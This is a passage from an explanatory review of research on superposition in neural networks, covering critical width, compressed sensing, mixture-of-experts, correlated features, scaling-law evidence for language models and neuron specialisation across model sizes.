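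Once the network is wider than m*, every feature has a vector, but the vectors still overlap. A network of width 1,000 represents all 10,000 features, so each has a tenth of a dimension on average. Giving each feature its own dimension would require a width of 10,000, nearly 30 times m*. As the network widens beyond m*, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m and the overlaps shrink, but they disappear only when m reaches n.

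Crowding, measured as represented features per dimension, was greatest around the boundary. It was about 29 at a width of 350. Below the boundary, extra width goes largely towards representing more features. Above it, all the features are already represented, so extra width can only reduce crosstalk.

For partial representation, the formula for r gives 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension at any width, much like the rule Elhage and colleagues found in their smaller models. The networks Guo and colleagues trained followed it only loosely, because crowding increased towards the boundary. They note that the rule holds only at greater sparsity than they could test.

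A network that represents only some of the features can still represent many times more features than it has dimensions. The boundary between partial and full representation is therefore also different from the distinction some researchers draw between weak superposition, where a network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions, and strong superposition, where it represents nearly all features with overlaps.

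### Rare features come last

Features in real data are not equally common. To study this, Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−ε), where a larger ε means a more unequal distribution. With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most common feature is about five times as frequent as the average feature and about six times as frequent as the rarest.

Unequal frequencies increased the critical width. In networks below it, more common features were more likely to have a vector. The theory simplifies this by assuming that a network adds features strictly in order from the most common to the rarest as it widens. With that assumption, it correctly predicted how the critical width changes.

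Rare features are at a disadvantage because representing a feature helps only on inputs where it is active and can cause false readings on all others. A rarer feature therefore needs a more negative bias relative to its crosstalk, which makes its readings less accurate when it is active.

The overall loss went down as the feature frequencies became more unequal, even though the network needed more width to represent all the features. With a skewed distribution, a network can do well on average by representing the common features accurately, so a lower loss does not mean that fewer features are missing.

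Even above the critical width, common features took up a larger share of the dimensions than rare ones and had less crosstalk. Their vectors were slightly shorter, because they needed less compensation for a negative bias. Among the features a network represents, a longer vector therefore does not indicate a more common feature.

When feature frequencies are very unequal, the boundary disappears. At ε = 2, vector lengths declined smoothly from common features to rare ones, with no gap between represented and dropped features. Guo and colleagues found a well-defined transition only up to an ε of about 1. Beyond that, it is better to ask how well a network represents each feature than whether it does.

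### The link to compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the whole list. The toy model has to solve the same problem, with the feature strengths as the long list and the activation vector as the measurements. A classical result is that if k of the n numbers are nonzero, about k log(n/k) measurements are enough. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n, so the number of measurements grows with the information needed to say which features are active.

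The critical width has the same form, with E in place of k. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that compressed sensing limits superposition. Its algorithms can do arbitrary computation, while the toy model has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so a width too small for the algorithms is also too small for the toy model. They also noticed that compressed sensing has transitions at which recovery abruptly fails, but they saw no obvious connection to the transitions in their networks, which concerned individual features rather than the recovery of a whole list.

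Guo and colleagues propose that the width at which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions is also the width below which training no longer represents every feature. Their evidence is that the two widths depend on E and n in the same way, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove it. In compressed sensing the directions are given in advance, while the toy model learns them and can also leave some features unrepresented.

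*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results about the thresholding step, specifically when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features, if every active feature has strength 1. For typical inputs and well-spread directions, this works with up to about m/log n active features. So k active features require a width of about k log n, which is close to the formula for the critical width. But to guarantee success on every possible input, the number of active features has to stay below about √m.

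The two results differ because the worst inputs are those whose active features all push a reading the same way. One of their illustrations uses 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of either 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair of directions. In the example they plot, the network correctly identifies six active features, but their formula guarantees correct identification for all inputs only up to three active features. A network above the critical width can therefore still misread particular combinations of features, even if its average error is small. Their theorems concern which features are active, whereas the toy model's loss depends on how strong those features are, so the theorems do not prove where the transition lies in a trained network.

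Cowsik and colleagues explain why the toy model recovers feature strengths less accurately than compressed sensing. Each output of the toy model is computed from one number, the feature's strength plus crosstalk, and cannot separate the two. A compressed-sensing algorithm uses the whole activation vector to search for the sparsest set of features that could have produced it, which can give the exact strengths. Cowsik and colleagues showed that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each number separately can reduce the loss by at most a constant factor.

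Cowsik and colleagues' formulas for the loss agree with those of Guo and colleagues on both sides of the boundary. But Cowsik and colleagues assumed that a large network treats identical features alike, and in their experiments the differences between features shrank as n grew. Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks split identical features into two groups even at n = 10,000. The results may differ because the split occurs only in a small part of the range that Cowsik and colleagues explored. For example, when each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the formula puts the boundary at a width of about 5% of the number of features.

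*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2026) also uses the compressed-sensing bound to estimate how much superposition a network can support. The paper is a broader synthesis that connects superposition in artificial networks with questions about neural coding in biology.

### What the theory leaves out

Guo and colleagues list several limitations. Their work depends entirely on the linear representation hypothesis, so it does not cover features that are not directions. The theory treats crosstalk as normally distributed noise, which leaves out the details of how features are arranged. They studied the loss over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set, and they have not checked whether the results hold for other architectures or losses. They considered only moderately unequal feature frequencies, and only correlations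 that treat all features alike.

All the features in these experiments also had equal importance, which removes one of the variables that determined the boundary in the small models.

Nobody knows E or n for a language model, so the formula cannot yet give its critical width. Guo and colleagues suggest that measuring how the critical width and the loss behave in language models might give an indirect estimate of how many features natural language contains, since both depend on the statistics of the data.

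## What besides width and sparsity moves the boundary?

Language models differ from the toy model in more than size, and each difference can shift or blur the boundary. Many of these models divide each layer into blocks and use only a few at a time. Their features are also correlated, and they have to compute new features as well as store existing ones.

### Networks made of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the block of neurons in each layer with several blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this the dominant design for scaling language models. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that such models would have less superposition. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every neuron uses computation on every token, so reserving one for a rare feature is wasteful. If idle neurons use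 no computation, giving each feature its own neuron takes no more computation than having features share neurons.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by splitting the toy model into experts. Each expert has its own matrix W, biases and hidden layer, and a trained router chooses which expert handles each input. They used two or three features and experts of width one or two, and varied the sparsity and the importance of the last feature. For each combination they trained ten models and kept the best. They then mapped where each expert dropped the last feature, gave it a dedicated direction or put it in superposition.

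With one expert, the maps had the same sharp borders as in the dense toy model. With two, some experts' maps still resembled the dense model's but had more gradual borders. Other experts mostly gave the last feature a dedicated direction. With more experts, the clear phase changes mostly disappeared. At sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, some maps were a patchwork of all three outcomes, perhaps because the outcomes had nearly equal losses.

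Some of this change comes from extra dimensions, because Chaudhari and colleagues kept the width of each expert fixed as they added experts. For example, two experts of width one have a dimension for each of two features. Training also became less stable with more experts, so some of the blur may come from runs that didn't find the best arrangement.

Another of their experiments avoids the first problem by dividing a total width of 20 among 1, 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 100 features. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. But the dense network had the lowest loss at every sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

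In principle, a mixture of experts could avoid superposition altogether by having one expert for every combination of features that can be active together. With 100 features and three active at a time, this would take 161,700 experts. Typical models have 8 to 128 experts per layer, according to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026).

Evidence from real models is mixed. Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX. They trained probes limited to a few neurons. Probes on experts did better than probes on dense models, especially when limited to one neuron. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Probes also did worse on the dense OLMo-7B than on its relative OLMoE, which uses a seventh as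 many parameters per token. However, the comparison favours experts, because each expert's probe saw only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, and the researchers picked the best expert from the whole model.

Lasy and colleagues instead asked whether each expert handles a single subject. They took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the router's choice of each expert and sorted them among about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single subject, all 20 would fall in one cluster, while 20 features drawn at random would fall in about 17. The features fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They attribute this to unrelated subjects rarely coming up together, which lets them share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a neuron.

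Less sharing among neurons does not necessarily mean less sharing in the residual stream. In the toy model, each expert has its own hidden layer, but in a language model, all the experts read from and write to the same stream, and splitting a layer into experts doesn't make that stream wider.

### Features that occur together

Suppose that features A and B of the two-feature network are each still active with probability p but are no longer independent, and B is active on a fraction c of the inputs where A is active. If the features are equally important and the biases are zero, an antipodal pair has a loss of cp/3. Merging the features, by giving them the same direction and reading each as half their sum, gives a loss of p(1/3 − c/4).

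| How often B is active when A is (c) | Loss if the network drops B | Loss as an antipodal pair | Loss if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.333p | 0.003p | 0.331p |
| 50% | 0.333p | 0.167p | 0.208p |
| 90% | 0.333p | 0.300p | 0.108p |

Merging becomes better than the antipodal pair when c passes 4/7, or about 57%. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to keep the loss from overlap low. Two very rare features that nearly always appear together interfere almost every time either is active, while two that never appear together can form an antipodal pair without adding any loss. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes simultaneous interference, between features that are active together, from alternating interference, which an active feature causes on an inactive one. Toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference.

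Elhage and colleagues' trained networks behaved much like this. With two pairs of features in a plane, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together got opposite directions. With three pairs that always occurred together, there was no room for this, so the network put the members of each pair side by side. It kept all six features apart when they were active on less than about 5% of inputs. As they became more common, it merged one pair, then two, and by about 25% it had merged all three.

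A larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features and a width of ten, gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the features that tended to be active together hardly overlapped. If language models do the same, interference on ordinary text may be lower than you would expect from the total number of features.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on real word correlations, using inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network placed words that often occur together in overlapping directions, so interference could help reconstruct them. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it captured more than half of the word's variance,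 because related words such as the band members' surnames increased its output for "Beatles". Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

This use of interference depended on width. Words formed clear clusters by meaning at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800, though weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, restored the clusters. Groups of related words also changed at different widths. As the network widened, the twelve months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. With realistic correlations, there may be a separate boundary for each group of related features rather than a single critical width. However, the network only copies its input, and words are a stand-in for whatever features a language model has.

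### Storing features and computing with them

A layer that can store a set of features may still be too narrow to compute them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons.

The simplest trained example is the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues. In one trained network, some neurons served two features at once instead of handling only the positive or only the negative values of a single feature. Such a neuron might compute ReLU(2A − B/2), which the network multiplies by ½ to get its output for A and by 2 to get its output for B. If B is −1 and A is inactive, the output for B is correctly 1, and the output for A is wrong by only ¼. If A is 1 and B is inactive, the output for A is correct, but the output for B is 4 when it should be 0. To correct this, the network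 uses part of a second neuron to subtract heavily from the output for B, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a layer with about n^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, can check for every pair among n features whether both are active. The layer makes a small error, and the result holds even when the input features are themselves in superposition. They also designed deep networks of width m that can imitate sparse logical circuits of width about m^1.5.

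Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit. Suppose a layer has to compute F output features, each of which depends on a particular pair of inputs. The weights must record which pair belongs to which output, and this takes about log F bits per output, or F log F bits in all. A layer of m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, F can be at most about m²/log m. They also built a network that comes close to this limit. (Checking every pair, as in the task of Hänni and colleagues, is a special case, because the weights do not have to record a selection.)

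The table compares the critical width for storage when 50 features are active on average to the number of neurons the limit requires for computation. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so only the growth is meaningful.

| Number of features | Width to store them, E log(n/E) | Neurons to compute them, √(F log F) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 265 | 303 |
| 1,000,000 | 495 | 3,700 |
| 100,000,000 | 725 | 43,000 |

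Computing a hundred times as many features takes more than ten times as many neurons, while the width needed to store them less than doubles. A large model may therefore run out of capacity to compute features long before it runs out of room to store them. The limit applies to on-or-off features and simple logical tasks, and nobody knows how closely the work of a language model resembles these. Adler and Shavit report that one technique from their construction later appeared in small networks trained in the usual way.

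### Limiting the number of connections

The number of weights usually grows with the square of the width. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) controlled the two separately in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

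They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they cut away as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss at a fixed level. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections.

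Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. This fits the idea that width reduces sharing more when the network cannot use the extra width to add connections. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

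These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit as a challenge. Below that size, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

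### How long the network trains

A network can also lack a feature because it has not trained long enough. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" on 1,024 features, where feature i was active with probability proportional to i^(−a).

When the student had a dimension for every feature, it learned them in order of frequency. Partway through training, it had learned about 400 and hardly started on the rest. If the teacher treats all features equally, the loss is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/a), where t is training time. At a = 1.1, doubling the training time reduces the loss by only about 6%.

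Narrower students had to use superposition, and the part of their loss that training could remove fell roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, whatever the value of a. Because the features shared dimensions, these students learned common and rare ones at about the same pace. The advantage was temporary, because each narrow student eventually stopped improving, and narrower students stopped at a higher loss, while the full-width student could keep improving.

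The student's feature directions were random and fixed, so it could not drop a feature as the toy model does. However, students with trainable directions improved at almost the same rate. The researchers could not explain why the loss falls as 1/t. Their results suggest that comparing language models is difficult, because a model could lack a rare feature due to too little width or too little training.

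### What changes together when a laboratory scales a model

None of these studies varied all the factors at once, so any ranking of them is a judgement. Computing capacity is the most closely tied to size, because a larger model of the same design has more neurons, more weights and a wider residual stream. Doubling the width can nearly quadruple the number of features a layer can compute. A larger model may therefore use its extra width to represent new features instead of spreading out the old ones.

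Training length is another factor, and it makes sense to increase it along with model size. In the teacher–student experiments, the best width roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in computation.

Routing through experts ranks third. Herbst and colleagues describe a trend towards more experts with fewer active per token, but a laboratory can enlarge a model without following that trend. A comparison between a small dense model and a large mixture of experts therefore varies width, training and routing together.

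Correlations between features rank lower because they come from the training data and change mainly when it does, though width still affects which groups of related features overlap. Weight sparsity ranks last because ordinary scaling doesn't change it and it is too expensive to use in the largest models. The best test of whether size itself changes how models store features is therefore to compare models that differ in size but share a design and training data.

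## Which regime are real language models in?

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that all of them are in strong superposition, where a network represents nearly all its features with overlaps. The conclusion relies on an analogy with the toy model, in which they could switch between weak and strong superposition.

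### Weight decay as a switch

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a feature keeps its vector only if the rest of training lengthens the vector faster than the decay shrinks it. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the decay in the toy model, including negative values, which pull each feature's vector towards a length of 1. With negative decay, the network can hardly drop even a rare feature.

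They trained about a thousand networks with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and some larger ones with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. By default, inputs had one active feature on average. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½, because most vectors had lengths close to 0 or 1 after training.

With enough positive decay, the represented fraction was close to m/n, so a network of width 100 represented about 100 of its 1,000 features. This is weak superposition. With negative decay, networks represented nearly all 1,000 features even at small widths, which is strong superposition. Changing the decay switched networks between the two regimes for every frequency distribution tested.

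In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a network's width determined whether it dropped features. Here, the training rule can determine this at a fixed width, so two models of the same width might be in different regimes because their developers trained them differently.

### How the loss falls with width

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, dropping a feature adds an error of 4/3 times its frequency. Under weak superposition, the represented features barely overlap and add almost no error, so the loss is about 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features. The trained networks' losses closely matched this prediction.

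How fast this loss falls depends on how common the dropped features are. If the network represents the m most common features, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, no features are missing, so the loss comes from interference between them. This loss is roughly proportional to the average squared overlap between features, so it falls as about 1/m, where m is the model's width. Liu and colleagues tested three very different frequency distributions and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

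The 1/m law fails when feature frequencies are very unequal. If α is above about 1.5, the network gives common features well-separated directions and packs the rare ones into a small region where they overlap heavily. The loss then falls faster than 1/m, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this exponent in their networks and gave a rough explanation but did not derive it.

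Guo and colleagues also found a 1/m loss, but only above the critical width. For one active feature among 10,240, their formula gives a critical width of about 9, so nearly all the larger networks of Liu and colleagues were probably on the wide side of that boundary. (The formula assumes many active features and equal frequencies, so this is a rough guide.)

The table applies the two laws to 50,000 features. It gives the loss at each width as a fraction of the loss at width 500.

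| Width | Weak superposition, α = 1 | Weak superposition, α = 1.9 | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

We can't tell which regime a network is in from its loss curve alone, because strong superposition produces almost the same curve as weak superposition with steeply declining feature frequencies. We also need to know how common the features are.

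### Evidence from four model families

A language model ends with an output matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activation vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction, which gives tens of thousands of features in at most a few thousand dimensions.

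In the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, even the shortest row of each model's output matrix had a length above zero, so every token was represented. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although no line was fitted because the data were noisy. Token frequencies in four text collections followed a power law with α close to 1. At that value of α, strong superposition in the toy model gives a loss that falls as 1/m, while weak superposition gives the slow decline in the table's second column.

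Next, they measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + constant

Here C and a are the same for every model, while the constant differs for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant accounts for everything that width doesn't affect, including the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 expected under strong superposition.

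A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and training text. The loss of the Chinchilla models falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents shows that loss falls with width with an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The toy model is trained on squared error, whereas language models are trained on cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct token. Liu and colleagues showed that when overlaps are small, the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width is also proportional to the average squared overlap. Their calculation assumes that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's row, so it ignores any errors from earlier layers.

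### Are tokens the right features?

Softmax helps explain why every token has a nonzero row in the output matrix. The toy model can drop a rare feature by outputting zero for it, which is correct on nearly every input. A language model can't do this, because softmax only compares scores, and a score of zero doesn't make a token improbable. The model has to keep a rare token's score well below the others, and one way to do this is to give the token a row that points away from common activation vectors. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason why language models reach strong superposition without negative weight decay. If they are right, the output matrix may represent every token at any model size, which would make it a poor place to look for dropped features.

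The 1/m trend in the overlaps is also weak evidence. As in the toy model, random directions overlap hardly more than the best possible arrangement, so a random output matrix would show the same trend. The trend suggests that the rows haven't collapsed into a small part of the space, but it can't show that training arranged them carefully.

A more serious gap is that the analysis leaves out all the intermediate layers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and treat the fit as support only for an interpretation of the output matrix. The features that matter for probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are mostly in the middle layers.

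Middle layers could represent far more features than there are tokens in the vocabulary. In the toy model, about m²/2 features can have nearly perpendicular directions in a layer of width m, and any more have to crowd together. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is within this limit at widths above about 320, and even Pythia-70m has a width of 512. But 10 million features would need a width of about 4,500, which is within the range of real models. So how crowded rare features are could change in the middle layers of models whose output matrices show no change. This might not show up in the loss either, since toy networks on both sides of the limit had exponents close to 1 when feature frequencies weren't too unequal.

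### Other reasons for a 1/m loss

Liu and colleagues mention two other theories that predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In one, many parameters perform the same task independently, each with some noise, and a wider network averages out more of the noise. In the other, the dataset stays fixed while the network grows, and the variation between training runs shrinks as 1/m. Both apply mainly to networks with more capacity than their data require. Liu and colleagues think language models are in the opposite situation, with many more features than dimensions. This seems right for models that see most of their training text only once.

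Weak superposition is harder to rule out. If language features had frequencies with α of about 1.9, weak superposition would also give an exponent of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues exclude this because token frequencies have α close to 1, but that argument works only if tokens are the features that limit the loss. Nobody has conclusively measured α for features in the middle layers.

Depth is another complication. A larger model usually has more layers as well as a greater width, so the fitted exponent may combine the effects of both. Liu and colleagues accept this, and argue that the two parts of the loss should be about equal in models with a sensible shape. Since then, two of them have tried to separate width from depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, propose the formula

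L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. They attribute the width term to superposition. The depth term comes from averaging out errors across similar layers, and the data term from how slowly softmax learns sharply peaked predictions.

They fitted this formula to 235 Chinchilla results. When they let the exponents vary, the width exponent was 0.87 ± 0.06, the depth exponent 0.97 ± 0.20 and the data exponent 0.34 ± 0.01. Results from another model family, Farseer, agreed with the prediction that loss falls as the cube root of model size when width and depth grow in proportion. But all Farseer models scale this way, so their results can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

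Separating width from depth did not bring the width exponent closer to 1. Both estimates, 0.91 ± 0.04 and 0.87 ± 0.06, are about two standard errors below 1, so either the law is only approximate at these sizes or something else contributes. The fitted effect of width is about what interference would produce, but the fit can't identify the cause.

The Chinchilla coefficients give a model with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers a width term of about 0.37 nats per token (the usual unit of loss) and a depth term of about 0.19. At a width of 4,096 and 64 layers, these shrink to 0.09 and 0.05. If the width term does come from interference, then interference still raises the loss of large models, but much less than that of small ones.

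### One regime at every measured size

Liu and colleagues' data support one regime for language models from 100 million to 70 billion parameters, with interference shrinking gradually as models widen. Within each family and text collection, loss plotted against 1/m was close to a straight line, and the slopes looked the same across families. If the smaller models dropped features that the larger ones represent, they should have some near-zero rows and their loss should fall more slowly with width than 1/m, but Liu and colleagues saw neither.

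Their method might miss a mild bend, though. It fits a single power law with 18 adjustable numbers, 16 of which are separate constants, so only differences between models in the same family can reveal the shape of the curve. A boundary could also lie below the smallest models. Liu and Gore left the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, out of their own fit to Pythia because width and depth did not yet dominate those models' remaining loss. A model below its critical width would also depart from the 1/m law, but small models can depart from it for many other reasons.

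Token frequencies make a boundary harder to see. Their α of about 1 is near the limit beyond which Guo and colleagues no longer found a well-defined transition in the toy model. Even if a small enough language model did drop tokens, the change from dropping them to representing them might be gradual.

Liu and Gore propose that models change regime during training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the rate of improvement depends on the statistics of the text. Later, the predictions become sharper and the loss follows the cube-root law. This is another way unequal training could be mistaken for an effect of size.

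Evidence of a change with size comes from even smaller models. For *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. They measured how strongly each model's outputs respond to changes in its input and how much these responses overlap. Among shapes of equal size with 10 million parameters or more, those with lower loss had weaker and less overlapping responses, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, there was almost no correlation. The relationship changes between these sizes, but the measure covers the whole network and doesn't count features, so it can't show that the models crossed a critical width.

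Sun and colleagues also found that the best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Liu and Gore's formula predicts a power of 1/3 for both depth and width. The small models might be too small for the formula to apply, but until someone explains the difference, we should be cautious about extending either result to much larger models.

### Students that are narrower than their teacher

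The closest anyone has come to testing for a boundary in language models is an experiment with distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". Students often stop improving at a certain loss, called a floor, however long they train. Sarkar and Deka (2026) argue in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* that the floor exists because the student is too narrow to represent all the teacher's features.

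Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers to estimate how many features the model has and how many are active at once. In layer 12, they counted 28,665 features, with about 218 active on an average token. The formula Guo and colleagues derived for the toy model, E log(n/E), then gives a critical width of about 1,065.

They then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher and different widths.

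| Student width | Loss floor (nats per token) | Predicted number of teacher features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.32 | 25,219 |
| 256 | 1.01 | 21,773 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 14,881 |
| 768 | 0.65 | 7,989 |
| 1,024 | 0.59 | 1,097 |

Wider students had lower floors, as the theory predicts. But every student was narrower than the calculated critical width, so the experiment never crossed the boundary. The floor also fell smoothly. A two-parameter fit based on the formula explained 99.3% of the variation, while an ordinary three-parameter power law with no boundary explained 99.8%. Five data points are too few to distinguish the two fits.

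By this calculation, the teacher is slightly too narrow to represent the features that the autoencoder found in it. Sarkar and Deka take this as a sign that the teacher is in superposition, which was already clear from its 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions. The result more likely means that the formula is correct only up to a constant factor, as in the toy model. The feature count is also uncertain, because the autoencoder had room for only 32,768 features and used most of them. A larger autoencoder might have found more, which would move the calculated boundary.

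Much of the floor doesn't come from width. The widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, yet its loss levelled off at 0.59, which is 44% of the narrowest student's floor. Short training seems a more natural explanation than the "architectural baseline" Sarkar and Deka describe, because the student's architecture is nearly the same as the teacher's. The students trained on about 500 million tokens, while Pythia models train on nearly 300 billion. Sarkar and Deka extended the narrowest student's training by a third, which lowered its floor by only 2.8%, but we can't infer from this how much the widest student would have gained from hundreds of times more text.

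They also tested the formula on toy models with 10 to 40 features, where the true features are known. The predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, but the body gives a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, which would normally mean very poor accuracy. The formula probably ranks widths correctly but predicts the size of the floor much less accurately.

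Linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about medicine, worked nearly as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher, with changes of at most about 3 percentage points. If the student did drop 88% of the teacher's features, these probes did not detect the loss. Tests for broad concepts are therefore unlikely to reveal a boundary even where one exists.

A better version of the experiment would include students well above the calculated critical width and train all of them for much longer. It would also check which individual features disappear as the student gets narrower, which Sarkar and Deka suggest for future work.

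### Above 70 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, because developers seem to have scaled models from 70 billion to 700 billion mostly by adding layers. Adding layers without increasing the width leaves the width term in the loss unchanged. The extra layers contain neurons that can compute new features, and those features have to share a residual stream of the same width. The larger model's residual stream might therefore be more crowded than that of a smaller model of the same width, even if the larger model's overall loss is lower.

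A limited search found no study that measures which regime a language model with more than 100 billion parameters is in. Liu and Gore compare the shapes of the GPT-3 models with their prediction for the best ratio of width to depth, but don't fit those models' losses.

The same search found no such measurement for mixture-of-experts models of any size. Liu and Gore predict that these models follow the same three laws with different coefficients, especially for depth, provided the underlying causes don't change. But the causes may not stay the same, because in the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues, splitting a fixed width among more experts reduced the number of features per dimension. Part of this would be easy to check, since comparing the rows of an output matrix requires only a model's weights, which are public for several mixture-of-experts models. However, this would give little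 evidence about the layers that contain the experts.

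## Do neurons become more specialised as models grow?

Some neurons become more specialised as models grow. When researchers look for a neuron that detects a chosen property, such as French text, they tend to find better matches in larger language models, though not for every property. Studies that start with the neurons and examine what each one responds to have found no such improvement with size. Both kinds of study cover the neurons inside the layers, which the analysis of output matrices leaves out.

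### Searching for a French neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, such as the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. The models share a basic design and were trained on the same text in the same order for the same number of steps, so they differ in little besides size.

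The researchers used k-sparse probes, linear probes that use at most k neurons. To probe for French, they took about 28,000 passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. In each layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons whose averages differed most between French and other text. They then trained a probe, discarded the neurons with the smallest coefficients and trained again, working down from 256 neurons to one. They scored each probe on held-out passages with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe catches most French passages and raises few false alarms.

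If a probe using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron. If the score keeps rising as the number of neurons, k, grows, the information is spread out. For example, probes with few neurons detected false statements of fact poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

### Four patterns

On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, but individual features followed four different patterns:

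- Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Many of the facts about people behaved like this, and so did some features of context, such as programming languages.
- Some features seemed to split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron then detects capitals in general, so a probe for capitals needs more neurons in the larger model.
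- Some features hardly changed. Parts of speech and compound words were about equally concentrated at every size.
- Some features varied from one size to the next in no clear order.

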